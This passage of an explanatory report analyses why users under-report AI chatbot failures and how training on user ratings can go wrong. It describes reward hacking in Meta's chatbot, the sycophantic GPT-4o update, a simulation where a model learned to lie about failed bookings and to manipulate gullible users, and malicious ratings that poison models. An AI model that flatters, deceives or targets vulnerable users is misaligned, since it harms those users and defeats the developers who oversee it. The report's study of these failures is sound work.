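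These percentages can't be used to predict how many chatbot users will send reports, because the participants were in a laboratory with a clear explanation of the problem and a button labelled "Volunteer Now". But a much smaller minority would be enough to get a flaw reported, even if everybody else stayed silent. If 1% of the people who notice a flaw enjoy reporting it, then among 1,000 who notice there will be ten such people on average, and the chance that there are none is about one in 23,000.

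When only ten people notice a flaw, the same 1% share of enthusiasts makes no difference to the outcome if the other users know about it. In the equilibrium with c/b = 0.1, ten people each report with probability 0.23. The other users report slightly less to offset the enthusiasts, and the chance that nobody reports stays at 8%. Enthusiasts make the group safer only when they outnumber the reports that self-interest would have produced anyway. They are therefore most useful for common flaws, where the ordinary user's reporting rate is lowest.

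Differences in the effort of reporting help in much the same way. A nurse who knows the right dose and has used the reporting form before may need 20 seconds, while another user needs ten minutes. *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2025) studies a version of the game in which people know their own cost of volunteering but not anyone else's. A larger group can be less likely to produce a volunteer, yet its members are never worse off on average, because the job increasingly falls to people who find it easy. As the group grows, everyone's expected gain approaches that of the person with the lowest possible cost. If that cost is 1% of the benefit, the chance that nobody reports in a very large group approaches 1%, rather than 10%.

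Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that people who want to help personally can overcome free riding unless the good needs widespread participation. This applies better to failure reports than to ratings, because ten enthusiasts are enough to report a wrong dose in a model's answer but can't supply 100,000 ratings.

### When one report is not enough

A developer that receives thousands of mistaken complaints may investigate a problem only when several reports match. If the developer requires m matching reports, a user's report makes a difference only if exactly m − 1 other people report the same problem.

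Suppose again that 1,000 people have noticed the flaw and c/b = 0.1. If the developer requires two matching reports, there is an equilibrium in which it receives 3.6 reports on average and has an 87% chance of getting at least two. If it requires five, the average rises to about 6.8, but the chance of getting enough falls to 81%. If it requires 20, no user's chance of sending the deciding report can reach 10%, so reporting is never worthwhile and the self-interested users all stay silent unless they can agree on who will report.

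No one reporting is also an equilibrium when the developer requires only two reports. Someone who expects nobody else to write has no reason to send a report, because a single report will go unread. Two groups of equally concerned users could therefore behave differently because people in one group expect others to report and people in the other don't.

Users rarely know the developer's threshold, which can make them more willing to report. If they think the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to five, each of the first five reports raises the chance of action by 20 percentage points, which justifies effort equal to 10% of the benefit. The problem then looks more like the one with ratings, where every contribution adds something. *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2014) works out the conditions under which the two kinds of model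 match.

Alternatively, one report may be enough, but the developer may overlook some. If each report has an independent chance r of leading to a repair, the chance that a large group gets no repair is c/(rb). If the developer overlooks half the reports, that chance doubles from 10% to 20%, even though users send more of them, about 3.2 on average instead of 2.3. If it overlooks more than nine in ten, users stop reporting. An ordinary user who got one reply to 20 reports, as the campaigners did, might well conclude that r was very low.

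Reporting can also take less effort per person when several people work together. Users who compare examples in a forum thread may each have less to test and write up. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) shows that a larger group can be more likely to succeed if the effort required of each volunteer is low to begin with and falls fast enough as more people volunteer. This is less likely to apply to a standard reporting form, which each user fills in alone.

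### Flaws that somebody has to look for

The parent found the wrong dose by accident, so the only effort was in sending the report. Finding a jailbreak usually takes deliberate work, which may produce nothing. Suppose a skilled tester who spends 40 hours has a one-in-20 chance of finding a universal jailbreak. Each discovery then takes 800 hours on average, or 24,000 times as long as the parent's two-minute report.

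Even if nobody else were looking, a self-interested tester would search only if the repair were worth more than 800 hours of their own time, and hardly any user would benefit that much. If others are looking too, the expected benefit of searching is even smaller, since one of them may find the same jailbreak first. The people who search without pay will mostly be those who enjoy the puzzle, want a reputation or are doing research. A bounty changes this calculation, and a later section examines the results.

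Finding any one jailbreak is a best-shot good, since one success is enough, but having many searchers still helps because nobody knows in advance who will succeed. If 20 independent testers each have the same one-in-20 chance of finding a particular jailbreak, there is a 64% chance that at least one will find it. With 60 testers, the chance is 95%. The extra 40 testers spend 1,600 hours to add 31 percentage points. That may be worthwhile for a jailbreak that helps people make biological weapons, but it is harder to justify for one that produces rude jokes.

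The tester may also lose something by reporting. A parent has no use for a wrong dose, but someone who finds a jailbreak may enjoy having a model that answers anything, or may be able to sell the method. A repair takes away both benefits. In the theory's terms, b can be negative for the only person who can report the problem.

Attackers don't have the same difficulty, because they keep the benefit of what they find. Varian considers a contest between one attacker and one defender in which the probability of failure depends on the difference between their efforts. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the defender makes just enough effort for the attacker to give up. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make the greatest possible effort and the attacker still continues. In this model, a user who gains a fraction of a second from each repair has too little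 at stake to deter an attacker. A developer that could lose customers or face a lawsuit has much more at stake, which is one reason to expect its own staff and the people it pays to do most of the serious searching.

### Predictions that evidence could contradict

Self-interest predicts that the number of ratings will stay about the same as the user base grows, so a tenfold increase in users would cut ratings per user by nine-tenths. Warm glow predicts that ratings per user will stay roughly constant. Self-interest also predicts that users will send half as many ratings if each takes four times as long, and fewer if they learn that the developer has hired raters. If none of the effects predicted by self-interest appears, free riding is a poor explanation of how people rate, however many ratings they send.

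For failures that people meet by chance, the clearest test of the theory is whether observers are less likely to report a widespread flaw than a rare one. If two flaws take the same effort to report and observers would benefit equally from their repair, the volunteer's dilemma predicts that 23% of observers will report a flaw that ten people notice, but only 0.23% will report one that 1,000 people notice. This assumes that observers know roughly how many people have noticed the flaw. If the rate is 1% in both cases, the observers aren't waiting for one another. Those who report may be enthusiasts, or the other 99% may gain too little from a repair or not know where to send a report.

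An experiment could separate some of these explanations by telling a random half of users that nobody has reported the problem. People who were leaving it to others should then report more often, while those for whom the benefit b is less than the cost c should not change their behaviour. Shortening the form should increase reporting in both groups if it lowers the cost enough. In the volunteer's dilemma with many observers, halving the cost from 10% to 5% of the benefit raises the average number of reports per flaw only from 2.3 to 3.0, but it halves the chance that nobody reports the flaw. A developer that judged the change by the number of reports might therefore underestimate its effect.

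The theory predicts that a few people will make most of the unpaid discoveries of jailbreaks that take deliberate searching, and that unpaid reports will become much rarer as the work gets harder. A model with ten times as many users should attract ten times as many unpaid searchers only if those users include ten times as many people who enjoy searching or want the recognition. The theory would be wrong about jailbreaks if large numbers of ordinary users spent days looking for them, privately reported what they found, and wanted neither money nor credit.

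## Ratings as a contribution that can help or harm other users

Collecting more ratings helps average out raters' random mistakes, but not the mistakes they share. Most people like being agreed with, so a parent who is wrong about a painkiller dose may give a high rating to an answer that confirms it. If many users make the same mistake and the developer trains the model on their ratings, the model can get worse for everyone, including people who have never rated an answer.

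### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Meta's engineers used the heart emoji, or "love" reaction, that users can attach to an answer, partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. That makes hearts a reasonable measure of satisfaction, but not of truth or safety.

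The engineers first collected a million answers, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. They labelled an answer 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't, so a user who did nothing still supplied a label. Hearts were so rare that the engineers over-sampled answers with hearts until they made up a tenth of the data.

Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when the model was right to refuse, so the engineers next tried to filter out examples that would teach it to comply when it should refuse. This made little difference, and they left most of the data as it was.

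They then trained a reward model, a second program that predicts how much users will like an answer. It can score any number of new answers that no user has seen. Meta's version predicted the probability of a heart. When users choose between two answers instead, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a user prefers A is

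P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a user prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit users' actual choices. Pairs are easier to learn from because both answers respond to the same question, whereas a single thumbs-up may only mean that the question was easy. But the difference seems small. In a test by Han and colleagues on public data, using single labels instead of pairs lowered accuracy by only about 3%.

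In the last step, Meta trained the chatbot towards the highest-scoring of four answers to each prompt. It also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, both based on paid annotators' judgements. Meta trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts received, then tested them on randomly assigned users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

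| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The heaviest weight produced 28% more hearts, but the helpfulness score fell by 16% and unsafe answers became slightly more common. The chatbot also became more cheerful and started to end conversations too early, because users often give a heart to a friendly goodbye. In one conversation it answered gibberish with repeated farewells. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones.

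Corrections that users type into the conversation can become training data too. If a parent writes that the packet gives a lower dose than the model did, software can pick out the message and have a model rewrite the original answer. The developer can then train on the rewrite alone, or on both answers with the rewrite marked as preferred.

A correction differs economically from a rating. The parent writes it to get a better answer, so the effort is worthwhile even if nobody else benefits. Any benefit to other users is a by-product, which the developer can obtain without relying on public spirit if it has permission to train on the conversation.

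### How many people rate, and which conversations

Most answers never receive a rating. Users gave a heart to about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, Google's in-house coding assistant, for nine weeks and found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. People rate far more often when feedback is part of the job. In a trial of an AI system for clinical genetics, 11 participants sent 96 pieces of feedback for 111 conversations, according to *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026).

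A low rate can still produce plenty of data. Meta's training sample included 100,000 answers with hearts. At a rate of 0.1%, collecting that many would take about 100 million messages, which is a lot for a small company but not for a chatbot with many millions of users.

A bigger difficulty is that the rated conversations aren't typical. Hearts on Meta AI were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with the chatbot. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, and explains this by saying that satisfied users often just leave. Complaints in the conversation are much more common. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages, nearly all of it negative. Their broad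 definition of feedback included rephrasing a request or asking for missing information.

The mix of raters can also change without the developer noticing. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share in which Claude might have undermined a user's own judgement rose over the year. The researchers could not tell whether Claude's behaviour had changed or different people had started rating. They suggest, for example, that as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users complain about them, so emotional conversations make up a larger share of those rated.

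### What a satisfied user may have missed

A rating records how a user feels about an answer when they rate it. People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily tell whether the one they get is true. Suppose 1,000 parents receive the wrong painkiller dose and only 50 check the packet. If 2% of each group rate the answer, with a thumbs-up from those who didn't check and a thumbs-down from those who did, it gets 19 thumbs-up and one thumbs-down. Ten times as many ratings would give 190 and ten, which would train the reward model more strongly to favor the wrong dose, even though the thumbs-down ratings are the only ones that point to the mistake.

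Ratings also come too early to reflect harm that takes time. Sharma and colleagues used software to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions, and found that those in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgements on the user's behalf or script a personal decision received a higher proportion of thumbs-up than average. Among conversations showing that some harm had already happened, the proportion was well below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message it had written and regretting it, but above average when they had come to believe something false. Users can mark down a harm they have noticed, but someone who has just adopted a false belief thinks they have learned something.

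Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, so this doesn't prove that users prefer harmful answers to harmless ones. An experiment by Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and her colleagues comes closer to showing that. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a chatbot that took their side or one that didn't. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) reports that people trusted and preferred the flattering chatbot, even though it made them less willing to apologise or accept responsibility.

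Part of the harm in that experiment falls on the friend or former partner who doesn't get an apology and has no say in the rating. The same study compared 11 AI models with members of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the forum had decided the person was in the wrong, the models still sided with that person 51% of the time. A user who wanted to hear that they were right would probably rate the models above the forum.

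### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, showed how training on user ratings can go wrong in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, alongside other changes that included better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

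An invented example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though neither signal has changed.

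OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. The new version did well in automated tests, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released the update.

The A/B test was a weak check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data OpenAI had just used to train the model. A model that has learned to please users will probably score well when users rate it. The expert testers were more useful because they judged something other than whether the model pleased users.

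OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering. It also endorsed harmful and delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday OpenAI started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

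User feedback therefore helped both cause and expose the fault. The ratings reached OpenAI as totals, in which a user who enjoyed a compliment counted as much as one who was alarmed by it. The public complaints included whole conversations, so anyone could see what was wrong. It is harder to say how much each contributed, because OpenAI lists user feedback among the things it monitored that weekend but doesn't separate public posts from ratings. OpenAI says only that ratings probably amplified the shift. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives a simpler version, in which OpenAI attributed the fault to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions.

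OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but less with false beliefs they never discover or harm to others. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that users still disagree about whether ChatGPT has stopped flattering them or has just become subtler about it.

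### A model that learns whom to manipulate

Flattery is easy to notice when every user receives it, but a simulation from the year before the GPT-4o update produced behavior that was harder to detect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations involved therapy-like support, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

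In the booking conversations, the booking system failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure for themselves and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In the therapy conversations, some users wanted approval for things like drug use or violence, and the chatbot learned to give it.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users manipulable, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others came across as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and kept giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. This happened even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

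A developer looking at average ratings could mistake this for progress. If the manipulable 2% of users went from giving a thumbs-up to half of the answers they received to giving one to all of them, the overall share of thumbs-up would rise by one percentage point. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem too, because the manipulative models scored about the same on them as before training.

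Two attempts to fix the problem had limited success. Mixing in conventional safety training data, even when it made up three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

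The simulation had no real users, and the researchers decided in advance that some simulated users would reward harm. It therefore shows what a model can learn from such raters, but not how common they are. Meta's later experiment used real people, and its results were milder. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, but the visible changes were mainly cheerfulness and premature goodbyes. Meta kept a separate safety signal throughout and broke down its results by type of conversation rather than by how vulnerable the user was, so it could easily have missed an effect on 2% of people.

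Sharma and colleagues tested whether users' apparent liking for disempowering answers carries over into a model's training. They took a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite replies that take over a user's judgement. Selecting the answers it scored highest neither increased nor reduced such replies by much. This kind of reward model is clearly a safer training signal than raw ratings, but it didn't correct the problem.

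### People who reward the wrong answer on purpose

Some raters know that an answer is unsafe and approve of it for that reason. Liu and colleagues found that the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples they read, users tended to praise the chatbot for going along with an improper request, and some used praise to encourage a jailbroken model to continue. A developer that rewarded every answer users praised would be training the model to comply with such requests.

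Other people may use ratings to try to change the model itself. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one ordinary user's malicious ratings can alter a feedback-trained model's behaviour for everyone, including what it presents as fact. A bad contribution to this public good can therefore reach as many people as a good one. Honest ratings can dilute malicious ones, but they are plentiful only on popular subjects. On an obscure question, a hostile user could be the only person providing ratings.

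### Whether corrections are more useful than ratings

Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they trained models using written corrections, which should be better training data than a thumbs-down because they contain more information. They took complaints from two public collections of conversations and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite the answers that users had complained about. They also had it answer the same questions from scratch, without seeing the complaints. They then trained two smaller models on each set of answers.

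Pairing two collections with two models gave four comparisons. The answers based on complaints gave better results in three of them on MT-Bench, a test of short questions, but worse results in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions. In one case, the WildBench score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

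Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback is good and that researchers have been measuring its effects badly. They asked models to improve answers that real users had complained about, with and without showing them the complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

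Some of that gain is unsurprising, since the complaint tells the model what to fix. But it also means that users supplied information the models often couldn't work out for themselves. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI judge decided whether each issue was resolved. On the real conversations, its agreement with human annotators was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.81 in a parallel test where the researchers had inserted known errors into the answers. Complaints helped there too, raising the success rate from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one.

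Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at the real conversations in which only the version based on the complaint had fixed the issue. They asked an AI judge which of the two versions was better, without asking about the issue specifically. The judge chose the corrected answer in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. Such judges seem to favour improvements in style, and they often miss errors that a similar model could not have fixed without help. A developer that relies on them may wrongly conclude that its users' corrections are useless.

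This could explain some of Liu and colleagues' disappointing results, because they also relied on automated scoring, but it doesn't easily explain why the same AI judge found gains on one test and losses on the other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't retrain any models, so they showed that a complaint helps to repair the answer it refers to, not that it makes a model better at answering other questions. The two studies are compatible if corrections contain real information that is hard to generalise.

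Many corrections shouldn't be generalised. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not found a mistake that affects anyone else. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify whether each complaint should apply to all future users who ask the same question, and 47.9% were classified as applying. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications. By that estimate, about half of the complaints could contribute to a public good, and the rest are useful only for personalising one user's answers. The share that concerns safety must be smaller, since a complaint that applies to everyone can also be about something like a broken spreadsheet formula.

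More detailed feedback also helps more. In the test with inserted errors, a full explanation of how to fix the answer raised the small model's success rate by 32 percentage points, while telling it only that something was wrong raised it by 10. For the large model, the gains were 9 and 3 points. A thumbs-down provides roughly the same information as the shorter message, so it helps, but only about a third as much as a full explanation.

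### When more ratings make a model safer

Suppose a developer lets users choose between two versions of a model and releases the winner. If each rater has a 55% chance of preferring the safer version, that version wins 55% of the time with one rating, 84% with 101 ratings, and 99.9% with 1,001. If each rater instead has a 55% chance of preferring the more dangerous version, perhaps because it is more flattering, the dangerous version wins at those same rates. Extra ratings make the developer more certain of what users prefer, so they improve safety only if the typical rater prefers the safer version.

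Ratings are most likely to help other users when the fault is obvious to the person using the model. Users can tell that a chatbot has insulted them, switched languages mid-sentence or refused a harmless request. More ratings should help a developer find and reduce such faults, even if most raters are in a hurry. More ratings are likely to do harm where the unsafe answer is also the more pleasant one, as with a false reassurance, an invented booking or support for a user's side of a quarrel. When the model gets facts wrong, ratings can help or harm, depending on whether users notice the error. Programmers often discover within a minute that code doesn't work, but a parent may never find out that a dose was too high.

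A developer can make ratings more likely to help other users by asking different people or asking at a different time. Pharmacists would rate answers about doses more accurately than parents would, and a user might judge relationship advice better a month later. The developer can also use some measures only for testing, not training, so that the model can't learn to score well on them.

Ratings are safer still when staff use them to choose which conversations to read. In the painkiller example, the 19 thumbs-up would far outweigh the one thumbs-down in training a reward model. A reviewer who opened the conversation behind the thumbs-down could check the dose against a reference and correct it for everyone. The 19 thumbs-up would then do no damage, and a malicious rating would waste some of the reviewer's time without changing the model. But this takes far more work per rating than automatic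 training, and it works only if at least one parent who notices the mistake presses thumbs-down.

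## How much goes unreported, and whether free riding explains it

As in the volunteer's dilemma, underreporting can mean either that users send fewer reports than there are failures, or that they send fewer than would be best for all of them together. If a model gives 1,000 parents the same wrong dose and 6% report it, the developer receives about 60 reports, probably more than enough to get the dose corrected. If the wrong dose reaches only ten parents, each with the same 6% chance of reporting it, the developer has a 54% chance of receiving no reports.

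A reporting rate can therefore be high enough for a common flaw and much too low for a rare one. Measuring how many failures go unreported requires a count of all failures. Judging whether too few are reported also requires an estimate of what one more report would be worth, which is even harder to get.

### What a count of reports can reveal

Suppose a chatbot has a million users and its developer receives 1,000 reports of harm in a month. It could be that 1,000 people were harmed and all of them reported it, or that 100,000 were harmed and 1% reported it. Some reports may be mistaken, so the number of people harmed could even be below 1,000.

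If h is the share of users who were harmed, t is the chance that a harmed user sends a report, and f is the chance that an unharmed user sends one, then

share of users who report = t × h + f × (1 − h).

The developer knows only the left-hand side, and many combinations of t, h and f would produce it. More reports don't show which combination is correct. If the total doubles the next month, the model may have become more dangerous, or a newspaper may have told people where to find the report button.

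Reports are more useful for comparing groups. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find groups that a system harms unusually often, even when nobody knows how many people were harmed in total. It defines the report-to-incidence ratio as the rate of reports divided by the rate of harmful events in the same population. With 1,000 reports and 10,000 people harmed, the ratio is 0.1. The ratio includes mistaken reports, so it can be higher than the share of harmed people who report. If 400 of the 1,000 reports were mistaken, only 6% of the people harmed would have reported.

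In their example, a group appears among the reports 1.75 times as often as it appears in the population. Suppose that the group is 100,000 of the million users and sends 175 of the 1,000 reports. It may have suffered more harm, or its members may just be readier to complain. Dai, Gradu and colleagues therefore assume a limit on the second possibility, which is that the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most 1.25 times the average. The group's rate of harm must then be at least

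1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

If 10,000 users were harmed, the average ratio of reports to people harmed is 0.1 and the group's is at most 0.125, so its 175 reports imply at least 1,400 people harmed. That is at least 1.4% of the group, compared with 1% of all users. If 50,000 users were harmed, the same calculation gives at least 7% of the group and 5% of all users. In both cases the group's rate of harm is at least 1.4 times the overall rate, because the unknown overall level of reporting cancels out.

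The limit of 1.25 is an assumption that the reports can't confirm. If the group were twice as ready to report, its rate of harm could be as low as 0.875 times the average, in which case the method would have picked out a group that was safer than average.

Estimating the share of a group that was harmed requires stronger assumptions. In another of their examples, a group is over-represented among reports by a factor of 1.5, its unharmed members report at the population's average rate, and its harmed members report at twice that rate. Half the group must then have been harmed, since the average of 1 and 2 is 1.5. But if harmed members report at six times the average rate, the estimate falls to a tenth of the group.

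### What is known about AI products

Data from a large US hospital system come fairly close to a reporting rate for an AI product. Its doctors could use an AI scribe, which listens to an appointment and drafts the medical notes, and could send written feedback on each draft from inside the app. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 50,123 appointments between June 2024 and October 2025. Doctors sent written feedback on 467 of them, or 0.93%. Of the 470 doctors, 415 sent none, and one sent 151 comments, almost a third of the total.

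About 72 comments described errors much like the wrong painkiller dose, such as misspelled drug names, incorrect doses or faulty instructions. That is roughly one comment for every 700 appointments. Nobody checked all the notes, so the true number of such errors is unknown. If 1% of the notes contained one, doctors reported about 14% of these errors, and if 10% did, they reported about 1.4%. Dai, Huang and colleagues point out that a doctor may correct an error without reporting it, so a lack of feedback doesn't mean the draft was right.

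The feedback also gives a distorted picture of which errors are common. The second-largest group of comments concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist sent so many. An engineer who ranked problems by the number of comments might conclude, without good evidence, that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine.

Ratings of general-purpose chatbots don't show how many failures go unreported either. Meta AI users heart messages they like, and most of the messages without hearts were presumably fine. A low rate of thumbs-down could mean that the model rarely fails or that users rarely report its failures.

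Public databases of AI incidents draw on fewer contributors and sources than their size suggests. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two that accept submissions from anyone. In May 2024 the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents and AIAAIC held 905. Both relied on volunteers and offered them no reward. Seven names on the AI Incident Database's list of submitters, including "Anonymous", accounted for about 70% of its incidents. Its leading sources were newspapers and technology magazines, so it mostly records incidents that journalists have covered and a few people have entered. If a parent notices that a model has given the wrong dose of a medicine and ignores the advice, the database is unlikely to include that failure.

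None of these figures measures the share of a chatbot's failures that users report. A developer could estimate that share with a method from medicine, in which researchers look for harm themselves and then check how much of it anyone reported. For example, pharmacists could review 10,000 randomly chosen conversations about doses. If they found 100 dangerous errors and users had flagged two of them, underreporting in the first sense would be 98%. The pharmacists could also count how many users had challenged the answer in the chat, which would help separate users who missed the error from those who saw it but didn't report it. The developer would need permission to read the conversations, and a sample of 10,000 would miss very rare flaws.

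### Flaws that don't spread on social media

Developers also learn about failures from public complaints, as OpenAI did when users mocked the flattering GPT-4o update. But social media exposes only flaws that people share as readily as that one. In their proposal for aggregated individual reporting, Dai and colleagues contrast the quick reversal of that update with the response to Reddit threads from about the same time. In those threads, people described severe mental health crises and "spiritual delusions" that seemed to have developed over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT.

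Those crises were much harder to fix, since some had begun before the update and restoring an older version would not have ended them. But Dai and colleagues suspect that the form of the complaints mattered too. On Twitter, likes and reposts showed roughly how many people had seen the same fault. The Reddit threads and the magazine articles that followed described individual cases, which a company can more easily treat as isolated.

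Even a large collection of posts can't replace a count of failures. On one ChatGPT forum, posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and an analyst could have spotted the trend almost as it happened. But without data on how people were using ChatGPT, they could not have worked out how many users were affected or whether the new model was the cause.

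Aggregated individual reporting is meant to catch problems that are serious but unlikely to spread. An administrator combines people's reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the product (such as a hospital), or an outsider (such as a regulator or charity). A developer can fix the model but may prefer to ignore the results. An outsider has less information and can't change the model, but it can publish what it finds.

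Combining the reports matters because a problem may be visible only in the pattern across them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the banks concerned, which have to respond, but a bank can answer every customer without anybody asking why so many had the same complaint. Academics have found troubling patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that has come from such patterns.

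A good system for combining reports could make better use of three reports from parents in different cities, but it can't recover a fourth that nobody sent. Organised groups could also flood it with complaints, as happens with online reviews. It is therefore better suited to finding problems than to estimating how common they are.

### Comparisons with medicine and aviation

Drug safety has the best measurements of underreporting. Most countries let doctors, and often patients, report suspected side effects to an official system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. These studies used intensive data collection to find side effects, then compared the results with official reports. The median underreporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%.

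Severity made less difference than one might expect. In general practice, the median share unreported was 95% for all side effects and 80% for serious ones, but in hospitals it was 95% for serious ones. Among 19 studies that looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85%.

Some of the most serious drug reactions also go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away, is life-threatening and hard to overlook. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study that found 674 cases over six years, only 4% of which had reached the national reporting programme. By contrast, at one Australian centre, reports had been made for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Differences in the cases and reporting systems could explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that local practice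 matters a great deal.

The 94% is the share of side effects that went unreported, so it doesn't show how many more reports were needed to keep patients safe. Vaccine reporting shows that an incomplete system can still be useful. According to Dai and colleagues, the US vaccine reporting system has given the first sign of several medically important side effects. During the Covid-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and later analysis of the reports helped to establish that the risk was raised mainly in younger men. Analysts could see that pattern without every case, as long as they had enough cases with the patient's age and sex, and some idea of how many people in each group had been vaccinated.

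Making reports compulsory doesn't guarantee people will send them. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, commissioned by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. They conclude that reporting systems may work better when reporters themselves want to reduce the risk, or when the system offers protection or some other incentive.

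Pilots have two incentives to report near misses. They report to a confidential system that NASA runs for the US aviation regulator, and in return they get some protection from penalties such as licence suspension. They also fly in the same airspace as everyone else, so they benefit directly if a dangerous procedure changes. But the number of reports doesn't show how many near misses go unreported. Finding that out would require an independent count of near misses, just as it would require an independent count of failures for a chatbot.

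In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of US reporting systems in health, transport and digital security to see what AI could borrow from them. They recommend starting with a narrow list of severe events, because a broad one attracts inconsistent reports and can bury the important cases. They would require developers to report those events and let users report voluntarily. They also warn that voluntary systems can suffer from underreporting even when they protect the people who report.

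Two of the limitations they describe are especially problematic for chatbots. First, reports are hard to interpret without base rates, such as how often people ask about children's doses. Health authorities can usually find out how many people received a vaccine, but only the developer knows how many asked a chatbot a particular question. Second, reporters must recognise the event. A pilot knows when another aircraft has come too close, but a parent may give the wrong dose, see no immediate harm and never connect a later illness with the chatbot.

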